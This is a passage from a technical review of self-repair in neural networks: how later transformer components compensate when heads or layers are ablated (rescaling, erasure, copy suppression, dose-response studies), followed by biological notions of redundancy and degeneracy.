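Self-repair is less of a problem when looking for a circuit, because that only requires deciding whether each component is in or out, without knowing its exact effect. Importance is also very uneven, with a few components mattering a great deal and most hardly at all. Suppose three heads contribute 2, 0.2 and 0.02 logits, and the model repairs 70% of each loss. Ablation then gives 0.6, 0.06 and 0.006, which are too small but keep the same order and ratios. McGrath and colleagues make the weaker point that automated ablation will still have some signal because compensation is usually incomplete.

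This argument holds only if repair is fairly even, or at least mild compared with the gaps between components. If the model repairs 95% of the first head's loss and none of the second's, ablation gives 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so the less important head ranks higher. Rushing and Nanda accept that repair can be complete or excessive on narrow sets of prompts, and that uneven repair can cause borderline components to be misclassified, but their own measurements show that repair is usually uneven.

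The problem occurs in GPT-2 small on a narrow task. The three name movers promote the right name more strongly than any other heads, yet the logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues removed all three. Ranking components by total effect would have badly underrated them. McGrath and colleagues warn that this may be typical, because the more important a component is, the more likely a network is to withstand its loss.

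Both sides can be right about different experiments. On varied text, where repair is usually partial, ablation probably picks out the components that matter most. But circuit researchers often work with a single sentence template, where the case for relying on ablation is much weaker. A heavy-tailed distribution of effects also doesn't help them find backups, because a backup has a small effect until the primary component is removed.

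Complete repair raises a further difficulty that better measurement alone would not solve. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect and no total effect is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. McGrath and colleagues ask whether to credit the layer that did the work or the layers that would have replaced it, and suggest that philosophical accounts of actual causation may help.

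### Larger models, tables and images

Most of the early work used language models with up to 7 billion parameters. In 2026, researchers measured compensation across a wider range of sizes and looked for it in models that handle tables and images.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to the Mary-and-John task. They used six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, and looked for the heads that attend to the right name and promote it. They removed enough of these heads in each model to take away a similar amount of direct contribution, about 0.8 logits, and then measured how far the logit difference fell. They split the result exactly:

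$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$D$ is the direct contribution removed and $H$ is the fall in the logit difference. $R$ is the part that is restored because heads that had been suppressing the right name suppress it less. $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final rescaling. The total repair, $D - H$, is Rushing and Nanda's self-repair, measured for a group of heads and on the logit difference.

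| Pythia model (parameters) | Direct contribution removed ($D$) | Fall in logit difference ($H$) | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models compensated for the whole loss and slightly overshot. An experimenter relying on the necessity test would conclude that these heads do nothing for the task, or even hinder it. In the two largest models, about two-thirds of the loss reached the output, and the same test would have detected the heads. On this task, ablation becomes more trustworthy as models grow. Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in OPT, another family of open models.

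The larger models still had backups, though. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the net change in the other attention heads restored only 0.07 logits. But when Gupta and colleagues held the heads whose changes had helped most at their original outputs, the fall in the logit difference grew from 0.58 to 0.88. There were 34 such heads in this model, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model. With so many heads responding, some changes may cancel others, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

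They also found compensation without removing any heads. They stored the weights of ten such heads in the 410-million-parameter model at very low precision, with deliberately poor settings. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. So the effect does not depend on deleting a component, and compressing a small model may appear to do little damage only because other parts compensate.

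Tabular foundation models are also transformers. They receive a table in which some rows have labels and predict the labels of the rest. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, skipped one layer at a time in six such models and tested them on 49 small classification tasks. They trained a separate decoder for each layer to turn its output into a prediction, so that they could track accuracy after the skipped layer. When they skipped a middle or late layer, accuracy dropped and then recovered over the following layers, most clearly in TabPFN(v2). When they skipped the first layer, accuracy generally did not recover. Skipping early layers reduced accuracy less in two of the six models, probably because those two process the table more heavily before the first layer.

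Lad and colleagues reported a similar pattern for language models in 2025, with early layers among the most sensitive and middle layers robust. Language models depend more on their last layer than the tabular models do.

Recovery of this kind is weaker evidence of self-repair than a change in direct effects. Later layers also improve the prediction in the intact model, so they might reach the same accuracy after a skip by doing what they normally do. Balef and colleagues separately trained a model with one layer that runs six times, and it performed almost as well as a model with six different layers. This suggests that successive layers do much the same work, which would make a skipped layer easy to replace without any special response.

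In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) studied image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks, which process an image's patches in sequence. In the smallest model, which classifies 82% of images correctly, mean-ablating one block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points. Ablating all six attention blocks together lowered it by 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the drops from ablating each one separately.

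They added a control that the language-model studies lack. For every ablation, they also made an equally large change to the same block with the values shuffled, so that the change was unrelated to what the block had computed. For single blocks, the shuffled change did almost as much damage as the ablation. A small drop after removing one block of this model is therefore weak evidence about what the block does, because almost any disturbance of that size at that point would have the same effect. They did find large differences with this control in a plain vision transformer, so it can detect them where they exist.

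Ablating all six attention blocks together did much more damage than the harsher of two shuffled versions, which caused a 7.8-point drop. The blocks evidently carry overlapping information that the model needs. Kousar and Zia describe this as compensation, but they did not track how each remaining block's contribution changed. Their results would look the same whether the blocks all do the same work at once, as in System 1, or take over from one another.

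## What produces the compensation

Several mechanisms can reduce the effect of an ablation, and more than one can act at once. The simplest involves no later attention head or neuron.

### Rescaling the residual stream

Before a transformer turns the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's norm. Removing a head usually reduces the norm, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream contributes more to the logits.

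Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for the cleanest case, a head in the last layer of a Pythia model, where no later component reads the head's output. Let $r$ be the final residual stream and $L$ the fixed vector that reads off the logit of the correct token, so that

$$\text{logit} = \frac{r \cdot L}{S}.$$

Ablation changes the head's output by $\Delta H$ and the divisor from $S$ to $S'$. The new logit is

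$$\text{logit}' = \frac{r \cdot L}{S'} + \frac{\Delta H \cdot L}{S'}.$$

The change in the head's direct effect uses the old divisor, so $\Delta DE = (\Delta H \cdot L)/S$. Substituting this and subtracting the old logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE.$$

Suppose that $S/S' = 1.02$, the correct token's logit is 15, and the ablation removes the head's entire contribution of 0.5. The first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component's output has changed.

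The repair comes almost entirely from the first term, so it depends on how large the logit already was. With a logit of 5 instead of 15, the same head and the same rescaling give a loss of 0.41. This dependence alone would make self-repair vary from token to token, as Rushing and Nanda observed.

Rescaling also raises the logits of competing tokens. If the runner-up has a logit of 5, it gains 0.1 while the correct token gains 0.3, so the gap grows by only 0.2. On the Mary-and-John task, the gap in GPT-2 small was between 2.5 and 3.6, so a 2% rescaling would restore only 0.05 to 0.07. An experimenter who tracks the logit difference on that task should therefore see much less of this effect than one who tracks a single large logit.

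Rushing and Nanda suggest that removing a head shortens the residual stream because components tend to write in similar directions, particularly when the head is strongly promoting the correct token and others are promoting it too. Removing a vector that points the same way as the sum shortens the sum, and its replacement is unlikely to point that way. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been promoting the token.

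Across many layers and models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% before averaging, so they point out that the result could also mean that rescaling exceeds the whole direct effect on about 30% of tokens. In places they also call it 30% of the self-repair, which is a different fraction.

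They had at first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose, but this part of the repair is a by-product of the arithmetic. It also depends on the experimenter's choices, so they recommend either freezing the divisor or avoiding zero ablation. McGrath and colleagues froze the divisor, so the 70% that later layers restored in Chinchilla must have come from the layers themselves.

### Erasure by neurons

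In System 3, N cancels part of P's output and stops when P is removed. McGrath and colleagues called this cancelling "erasure" when they saw late MLP layers do it, and Rushing and Nanda use "anti-erasure" for cancelling that disappears after an ablation. They count a case as erasure only if the later component responds to the earlier one. If a third component drove both P and N, N would keep pushing the logit down after P was removed, so the drop in the logit would not shrink.

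An MLP layer has thousands of neurons, each of which adds its own fixed vector to the stream in varying amounts. To see which neurons were responsible for the repair, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. For each of the tokens on which that layer repaired the most, they found the single neuron that repaired the most. In most cases, this neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation.

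The MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit. A researcher who looked only at the layer's total effect would therefore have missed the erasure and seen the layer raise the logit even more, which looks like a backup at work.

A few neurons produce much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, yet the top neuron alone compensated for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But adding up only the top neurons' contributions gives a misleading total, because many others also shift slightly, some up and some down. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change by small amounts that largely cancel. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron was an erasing one on average.

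The neurons involved also differ from prompt to prompt. For the Pythia-160M head, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens. This is evidence against a small set of dedicated repair neurons. Rushing and Nanda suggest a link to "suppression neurons", which other researchers had found to lower the probability of groups of related words.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

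The function of the erasing component helps explain the erasure. The best-studied case is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. McDougall and colleagues found that it does much the same thing throughout ordinary web text.

Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict a repeat of "love", since words that have appeared once often appear again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This requires only a prediction in the residual stream that matches a word earlier in the text, not information about names or grammar.

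McDougall and colleagues inferred much of this from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to the token makes its logit one of the ten that the head lowers most. When the residual stream predicts a token, the head attends to that token more strongly than to any other in 95.7% of cases.

They then removed everything else head 10.7 does, keeping only its attention to words the model was already predicting strongly and only the part of its output that lowered those words' logits. The remaining part reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. This result is somewhat less specific to head 10.7 than it sounds, because the same two filters also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, though none scored as high.

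On the Mary-and-John task, copy suppression by head 10.7 and the other negative head, which is not specific to damage, accounts for the 39% of the compensation already described.

It is less clear why a model would learn to suppress its own predictions. McDougall and colleagues offer several theories, including that such heads curb overconfidence or correct crude copying by earlier layers. In support of the overconfidence theory, removing head 10.7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. The heads may also have formed for one reason and acquired another use later. Either way, suppression can be useful in the intact model, so there is no need to explain why training would favor protection against an ablation that never happens.

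The negative heads also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 has suppressed a word, the other negative head, 11.10, has less of a prediction to act on. If an experimenter ablates 10.7, then 11.10 suppresses the word more. This is also self-repair, but it restores suppression of the predicted word.

Copy suppression does not explain the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues split the output of the name movers into the part that directly raises the logit of the right name and the remainder. Removing the first part from what the later heads use to decide where to attend made little difference to most of the backups, so whatever holds them back must lie mostly in the remainder. Even head 10.7 depended partly on the remainder, which McDougall and colleagues could not interpret.

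### A running guess

The iterative inference hypothesis explains the backups more naturally. It holds that the residual stream carries a provisional prediction of the next token, which each layer updates to reduce its error. Many heads might then be able to make the same correction. The earliest head to detect that the correction is needed makes it and writes a signal to the stream that it has been made. If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal is missing, and a later head makes the correction instead.

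Rushing and Nanda discuss this hypothesis as a way to make sense of self-repair, but call it speculative. It would also explain erasure, since a layer that reduces error would lower a guess that is too confident as well as raise one that is too weak. Covering both effects makes the hypothesis attractive but hard to refute.

If heads leave a sign that a job is done, a head that reads its own output should do less. Researchers tested this by adding a head's output to the same head's input and running the model again. The direct effect of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium fell, and it fell further when they added three or five times the output. Some heads were "self-repressing" in this way, others became stronger, and others showed a mixture. Some of the fall may come from the rescaling each layer applies to its input, since adding a large vector shrinks the rest of that input.

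The backup heads fit the hypothesis well because they attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying, and they can move names themselves on other text.

But much of what researchers know about transformers does not fit iterative inference well. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small prepare an input that the name mover heads need, rather than improving a guess at the next word, and the circuit depends on the heads working in that order. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression that models do not compensate for the loss of previous token heads and induction heads, although the evidence on induction heads varies between models. They suggest that some jobs may be so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them, and that others may take too many resources for several heads to duplicate. If so, iterative inference would describe late steps, such as copying a name into the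 output, but would explain little about the earlier steps that find the name.

### Neighbouring layers that correct each other

Patrawala and colleagues tested more broadly whether layers revise what earlier ones wrote. They measured the cosine similarity between the outputs of different layers on the same token. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If layers only added information, adjacent layers should score around zero or above.

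In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, they scored about −0.2 on average, and as low as −0.4. Layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or mildly aligned. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model. The models learn it during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through and had begun to appear by 21%.

The correction is selective. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to small changes along each of the directions in which the previous layer wrote most strongly. For pairs of layers that oppose each other, the responses fell into two groups. The later layer cancelled the change almost exactly along some directions and increased it by about half along others.

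They suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, after gathering more context, deletes those that do not fit. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next would delete the wrong ones. They did not test this account directly, but the corrections become more frequent later in a text, where there is more context to gather.

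If the next layer always removes part of what a layer writes, ablating the layer also removes the need for that correction, so the net loss is smaller than the layer's output. This is a form of erasure that occurs across whole layers and at nearly every token. It probably contributes to self-repair, but how much is unclear. Patrawala and colleagues measured directions in the residual stream, and much of what they saw may never affect the logits. The correction they found also comes from the next layer, whereas in the Chinchilla example layer 20 compensated for the loss of attention layer 18.

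A model can have components that strongly counteract others without each layer generally reversing the previous one. GPT-2 and Phi lack this pattern of reversal, yet GPT-2 small contains one such component, head 10.7.

### Ablation as a dose

All these studies removed a component and looked at what changed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is the wrong experiment for finding what causes the compensation, because a removal gives only one data point. After a removal, a component that switches on when another fails can look identical to one that always responds in proportion to the other. Telling them apart requires gradually turning down the component that these studies removed.

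Four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) were given a simple statement and asked whether it was true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The verdict was measured as the gap between the average logits of words like "true" and words like "false".

In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core and adjusted them on the dose scale introduced earlier, from $\lambda = 1$ (intact) through 0 (no information about which statement is true) to −1 (the partner statement's activation) and beyond.

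They then searched the models' weights for later components to watch, choosing ones that directly raise or lower the logits of words about truth and falsity in any language. They fixed this list before running any doses. Each entry is a single neuron or a single direction in which a head or MLP layer writes. The core could reach 81 of the entries.

At each dose, they replaced one of these components' activation with its activation on the partner statement, whose core they had dosed in mirror image. The amount by which the verdict fell is the component's contribution, $E$. A negative $E$ means that the component was working against the right answer. Between the doses of −1 and 1, the contributions followed a nearly straight line:

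$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here *own* is what the component contributes when the core carries no information, and $\gamma$ is the strength of its response to the core. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component contributes more as the core weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If $\gamma$ is positive, it passes on the core's signal, and they call it a relay. The table applies the formula to four of their fitted components. The lines fit the first two closely and the last two loosely.

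| Component | own | $\gamma$ | $E$ at $\lambda = 1$ (intact) | $E$ at $\lambda = 0$ | $E$ at $\lambda = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, a neuron in layer 27 | −1.790 | −1.162 | −2.952 | −1.790 | −0.628 |
| Llama, a direction in head 22.1 | 0.003 | −0.007 | −0.004 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Mistral, a direction in head 22.20 | 0.302 | −0.083 | 0.219 | 0.302 | 0.385 |
| Qwen, a neuron in layer 24 | 0.171 | 0.086 | 0.257 | 0.171 | 0.085 |

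The Qwen neuron in layer 27 works against the right answer at every dose shown, but less so as the core weakens. Removing the core's information raises the neuron's contribution by 1.162 logits, which would count as compensation in an ablation study.

Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines using only doses of 1, 0 and −1. They then tested doses of ½ and −½, and the lines predicted 65% to 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model.

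They conclude that the counterweights were already opposing the core in the intact model, and that removing the core releases this opposition rather than recruiting new components. On this account, a good deal of the noise in earlier work came from the ablations. A resample ablation barely changes the core's signal when the replacement comes from the same class of statement, but reverses it when the replacement comes from the opposite class, so the size of the intervention varies widely by chance when the experiment is repeated.

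### Predicting the response from the weights

If the response is a fixed property of the model, it should be detectable from the weights alone. For each component, Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes with the directions that the component's weights read, and scored the match against 2,000 randomly chosen readers in the same layer. Components with better matches tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models.

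The match predicts only the ranking, not the value or sign of $\gamma$, so the weights alone cannot distinguish a counterweight from a relay. The match also tracks a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it tracks the slope, and the two are hard to separate because that contribution is $\text{own} + \gamma$. The weights indicate which components the core is likely to affect, but an experiment is still needed to find out how it affects them.

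### The same test in GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the Mary-and-John task, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Only heads in layers 10 and 11 can respond to these two. They tested ten: the third name mover, both negative name movers, and seven that they class as backups. (One of the seven, 11.6, is not on Wang and colleagues' list.)

Seven of the ten heads followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by 11.2 at −0.13. The third name mover, 10.0, was also a counterweight, so even a head that contributes heavily to the intact model's output responds to the loss of the others. Here the weights show how the core influences later heads. Its output matched the part of those heads that determines where they attend (a rank correlation of 0.82), not the parts that determine what they copy.

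The three heads that did not fit are 11.10, 10.1 and 10.6. The response of 11.10 fell and then rose as the dose changed. Ahmad and colleagues traced this to 10.7, which passes on much of the core's influence to 11.10 and was free to change. When they dosed 10.7 along with the core, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' observation that these two negative heads compensate for each other.

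The slopes for heads 10.1 and 10.6 were too small to distinguish from zero. This is a problem for the theory, because these are two of the backups that behave most like name movers.

### How far the dose law reaches

The main limits concern the choice of task, doses and components.

Ahmad and colleagues studied one true-or-false question, read at a single answer position, plus the Mary-and-John task. They leave open whether the law holds when a model writes longer text. On the main task, they picked components with readable outputs, which would have excluded a compensating neuron with no obvious connection to truth. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays therefore describes only the components they picked.

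In the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the components they followed also restored only roughly 6 to 11% of the verdict that the intervention destroyed. McGrath and colleagues measured 70% for all later layers together. The two figures come from different interventions and different kinds of component, so the gap does not show that other causes produced the rest of the repair, though they may account for much of it.

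The response levels off at doses beyond −1, where only ten of the 68 components stayed on their lines. Ordinary ablations often give doses outside the range from −1 to 1. On the Mary-and-John task, mean ablation of head 9.6 did so on 40% of prompt pairs, and on the main task mean ablation gave doses of up to 5.1 in size. The law is therefore least reliable for a sizeable share of the ablations it is meant to explain.

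Even within the range, the straight line is only an approximation. A quadratic curve through the same three doses predicted the two extra doses with about a sixth of the line's error, though the curvature was small and hardly changed the slopes. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their extra doses show that the response is smooth, but not that it is linear. A smooth response is still evidence against a component that does not respond at first and then switches on abruptly.

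### Why the estimates for rescaling differ

Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether rescaling could explain their results and found that it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in a component's contribution. Rushing and Nanda's figure was 30%, but the two figures are compatible because they are fractions of different quantities.

Rushing and Nanda measured how much of a lost head's contribution comes back in the correct token's logit. Rescaling multiplies the whole logit, so a 2% increase in a logit of 15 restores 0.30, which is most of a contribution of 0.5. Ahmad and colleagues measured the change in one later component's contribution, and there the 2% applies only to that contribution. For the layer-27 Qwen neuron on true statements, a 2% increase in size would take the contribution from −2.86 to −2.92, a change of 0.06 in the wrong direction. That neuron's contribution actually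 changed by as much as 7 logits. Contributions also repeatedly went from negative to positive, which rescaling cannot cause.

The interventions also differ. Deleting a head usually shortens the residual stream, whereas swapping in an activation from the opposite statement deletes nothing and, at large doses, lengthens the stream. The 4.5% figure comes from one of these extreme doses, and the largest figure within the normal range was 0.6%. Ahmad and colleagues checked only three of their four models, using 50 pairs and one prominent component for each. They say their check does not carry over to experiments that delete components. It therefore gives no reason to doubt the 30% figure, which in turn does not undermine the dose law.

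### Recruitment or release

When an earlier component fails, a later one may compensate by doing something new or through release, by opposing the prediction less. The evidence for release is strong for head 10.7 and the erasing neurons. They oppose the prediction in the intact model, have an ordinary function there, and reduce their opposition when the prediction weakens.

The dose law does not support the general claim that nothing is recruited. The Mistral component already supported the right answer, at 0.219, and it supports it more as the core weakens. The table counts it as a counterweight because its slope is negative, but it has no opposition to release. McGrath and colleagues used the term "hydra effect" for a later component increasing its support when an earlier one fails.

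A backup can also fit the dose law exactly. In System 2, with the input on, let P take any value from 0 to 1, let B equal $1 - P$, and let the output equal $P + B$. As an experimenter turns P down from 1 to 0, B's contribution rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. With $\lambda = P$, this is the dose law with $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$, and B contributes nothing in the intact system. A straight line rules out a sudden switch, but it doesn't distinguish a backup that fades in from a counterweight that fades out. To tell these apart, we have to look at $\text{own} + \gamma$, the contribution before anything was removed.

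By that measure, the largest compensators Ahmad and colleagues found initially worked against the answer, though some small ones did not. In a second experiment, they disturbed the verdict with a learned change to the models' internal activations. In Llama, an output channel of one attention head then went from almost exactly zero to about 0.03 logits of support. The change is tiny, but it is the pattern one would expect from a dormant backup.

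Patrawala and colleagues' results are also mixed. The next layer's correction shrinks in step with the previous layer's output, as a standing counterweight would, but when they cancelled that output completely, the correction often turned into support. A negative slope with a positive *own* would produce that reversal without any switch. They warn that such extreme interventions put the model in states it never normally enters, and that the reversal may come from an unrelated form of self-repair.

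The backup heads of GPT-2 small remain the best candidates for recruitment. Head 10.6 barely responded to the doses, but its direct contribution tripled when Gong and colleagues deleted all three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues write that it would be "genuine gating" if a component with almost no response in the intact model became active under ablation, and their results do not rule this out. Head 10.6 may be such a component, although the two studies removed different heads and measured contributions differently. The case is less clear because Ahmad and colleagues found reliable slopes in all ten heads when they chose the replacement activations another way.

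The design of the dose experiment may also hide this kind of response. Moving along the scale changes which name the name movers promote, but the part of their output common to both names stays the same, even at the midpoint. If that part signals that some name has already been copied, and this signal keeps the backups inactive, they will stay inactive at every dose. Deleting the heads removes the signal. McDougall and colleagues' finding that the backups respond mostly to something other than the promoted name fits this explanation, but nobody has yet tested it by varying the shared part of the name movers' output separately.

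## Redundancy and degeneracy as defined in biology

Biologists have more exact terms than "backup" for parts that can do each other's work. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and Complexity in Biological Systems*, use "redundancy" only for identical parts that perform the same function, and "degeneracy" for structurally different parts that do so. Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, notes that "degeneracy", which here does not mean decay, comes from immunology, where it refers to different antibodies that bind the same antigen.

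Identical parts respond the same way under all conditions, while degenerate parts, according to *Networked buffering*, do so only under some. Degenerate parts can substitute for each other on one task and do different things on another.

Most of Edelman and Gally's genetic examples, which Figdor summarises, are gene deletions that had surprisingly little effect. Researchers deleted more than 500 yeast genes one at a time, and fewer than half of the cultures grew measurably worse. This is weak evidence of degeneracy, because a gene whose deletion has no effect in the laboratory may have a substitute or may have no function under those conditions. A pair of fruit fly genes is better evidence. One produces fasciclin, a protein on the surface of neurons that helps cells stick together, and the other produces the Abelson tyrosine kinase, an enzyme inside the cell. The two proteins have no obvious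 similarity. Deleting either gene causes no gross abnormality in the nervous system, but deleting both causes major defects.

Neural examples of degeneracy include people born without the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. These people seemed to have no psychological abnormalities until more detailed tests found subtle ones. So whether another structure counts as performing the same function depends partly on how closely researchers have measured it.

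Edelman and Gally also argue that natural selection requires degeneracy. Selection needs genetic variation, but if each trait depended on a single gene, most mutations would probably be lethal.

What Edelman and Gally call degeneracy also goes by other names. *Neural circuit function redundancy in brain disorders* (2021) calls it "redundancy", and *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* lists "functional redundancy" and "distributed robustness" among its other names.

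### Measuring redundancy

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of Degeneracy and Redundancy in Biological Networks*, defined both terms mathematically, so that nobody has to judge by eye whether two parts are alike. They used mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a coin toss decides whether a lamp is on, seeing the lamp settles how the coin fell, and the two share 1 bit of information. If the lamp ignores the coin, they share none. In symbols,

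$$MI(X;O) = H(X) + H(O) - H(X,O), \qquad H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

$H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits, and $H(X,O)$ is the uncertainty about the pair.

Mutual information runs both ways, so it cannot show whether the parts drive the output or the reverse. Tononi and colleagues therefore inject random noise into the parts and measure how much of it reaches the output. For a system $X$ with parts $X_1$ to $X_n$ and output $O$, the redundancy is

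$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{n} MI(X_j;O) - MI(X;O),$$

the total that the parts convey one at a time minus what they convey together.

Take two parts, A and B, and an output that is on if either part is on, as in System 1. Both parts start off. If a coin toss sets A while B stays off, the output copies A, so A conveys 1 bit. B also conveys 1 bit. If separate coin tosses set both, the output is off only when both parts are off, which happens a quarter of the time. The parts fully determine the output, so the information they convey together equals the output's entropy:

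$$MI(AB;O) = -\tfrac14\log_2\tfrac14 - \tfrac34\log_2\tfrac34 \approx 0.81.$$

The redundancy is $1 + 1 - 0.81 = 1.19$ bits. If A and B each controlled a separate output, they would convey 2 bits together and the redundancy would be zero.

The answer changes if both parts start on, as they do in the intact System 1. Tossing a coin for A now makes no difference, because B keeps the output on. A conveys nothing, B conveys nothing, and the formula gives $-0.81$, even though the system is a textbook case of overdetermination. The necessity test fails here for the same reason. (In a system that simply adds up its inputs, the starting point would not matter, since A would have the same effect whatever B was doing.)

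The measure of degeneracy also considers groups of parts of every size $k$:

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\langle MI(X^k;O)\rangle - \frac{k}{n}\,MI(X;O)\right].$$

The angle brackets mean an average over all groups of $k$ parts. The formula adds up how much more the average group conveys than its proportional share. With two parts, $D$ is always half of $R$, so only a larger system can distinguish them.

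Suppose four switches each reverse any lamp they are wired to, like the switches at the two ends of a hallway. Each switch alone conveys 1 bit.

| Wiring | Conveyed by all four switches | $R$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each switch has its own lamp | 4 bits | 0 | 0 |
| All four switches reverse the same lamp | 1 bit | 3 | 1.5 |
| Two switches reverse lamp 1, one reverses lamp 2, one reverses both | 2 bits | 2 | 1.83 |

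In the last row, a typical group of one, two or three switches conveys 1, 1.83 or 2 bits, against proportional shares of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The excesses add up to 1.83. So the system with overlapping but unequal switches has less redundancy and more degeneracy than the system with identical ones. Tononi and colleagues found the same ordering in simulated neural systems. Degeneracy was low when every element acted independently or when many acted alike, and high when elements could affect the output in similar ways but also had independent effects.

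These measures are hard to apply to large systems. The number of possible groups of parts doubles with each added part, so the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ groups. *Algorithmic Perspectives of Network Transitive Reduction Problems* gives the lack of efficient ways to compute such measures as one reason they have not become common in biology.

### Different circuits with the same rhythm

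In crustaceans, a small cluster of neurons produces the pyloric rhythm, a three-part pattern of activity that drives muscles in the stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely such a circuit has to be tuned. They modelled it as three neurons connected by seven synapses. Each neuron came in five or six versions, and each synapse had five or six possible strengths, starting from zero. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

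About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of these circuits' rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. They kept the circuits that fell within the animals' normal range on all 15, which left 452,516, or 2.2% of the total. These included all 150 possible combinations of neurons and, for six of the seven synapses, the full range of strengths. The seventh synapse was almost always weak, as it is in the living animal.

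Some of the successful circuits had one or more synapses set to zero, but Prinz and colleagues caution against concluding that those synapses are unnecessary. Their model neurons all fire regularly in isolation, but some neurons may be chaotic when isolated, and in that case seemingly spare synapses can keep the rhythm stable. Such a synapse would seem redundant only because it was not tested under the conditions in which it matters.

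A search like this shows which circuits could produce the rhythm, but real animals might use only a few of them. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models can settle how neural circuits are actually built. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* reports that recordings have since confirmed that animals produce the same rhythm with different underlying structures. These recordings support the prediction that animals vary, but not that they vary as widely as the models did.

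### Variation between individuals and redundancy within one

The pyloric models don't show that any one lobster has a spare synapse. Cutting a particular synapse might stop the rhythm in one lobster, even though another lobster keeps its rhythm without that synapse.

Suppose that half of a group of animals rely on part A for some behaviour, and the other half rely on part B. Removing A stops the behaviour in half of them, and the necessity test gives the right answer for every animal. But the group average wrongly suggests that A produces half of the behaviour, which is true of none of them. If instead every animal has both parts and either is enough, the test misses A in all of them.

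Figdor separates degeneracy within an individual at one time from degeneracy across individuals and within an individual across times. *The Brain's Best Kept Secret Is Its Degenerate Structure*, by Albantakis, Bernard and colleagues, defines degeneracy broadly enough to include both kinds, as multiple sets of solutions that produce very similar performance. An alternative can hide a part's contribution from a necessity test only if the same individual already has it or develops it before the experimenter tests the behaviour.

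Brain imaging often picks up differences between individuals. In one study that Figdor describes, 12 healthy people did a task such as matching words to pictures, and some had active areas that did not appear in the group average. Researchers usually treat such differences as noise. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* likewise measures degeneracy between separately trained artificial networks. Differences between networks provide little evidence about whether any one of them contains a backup.

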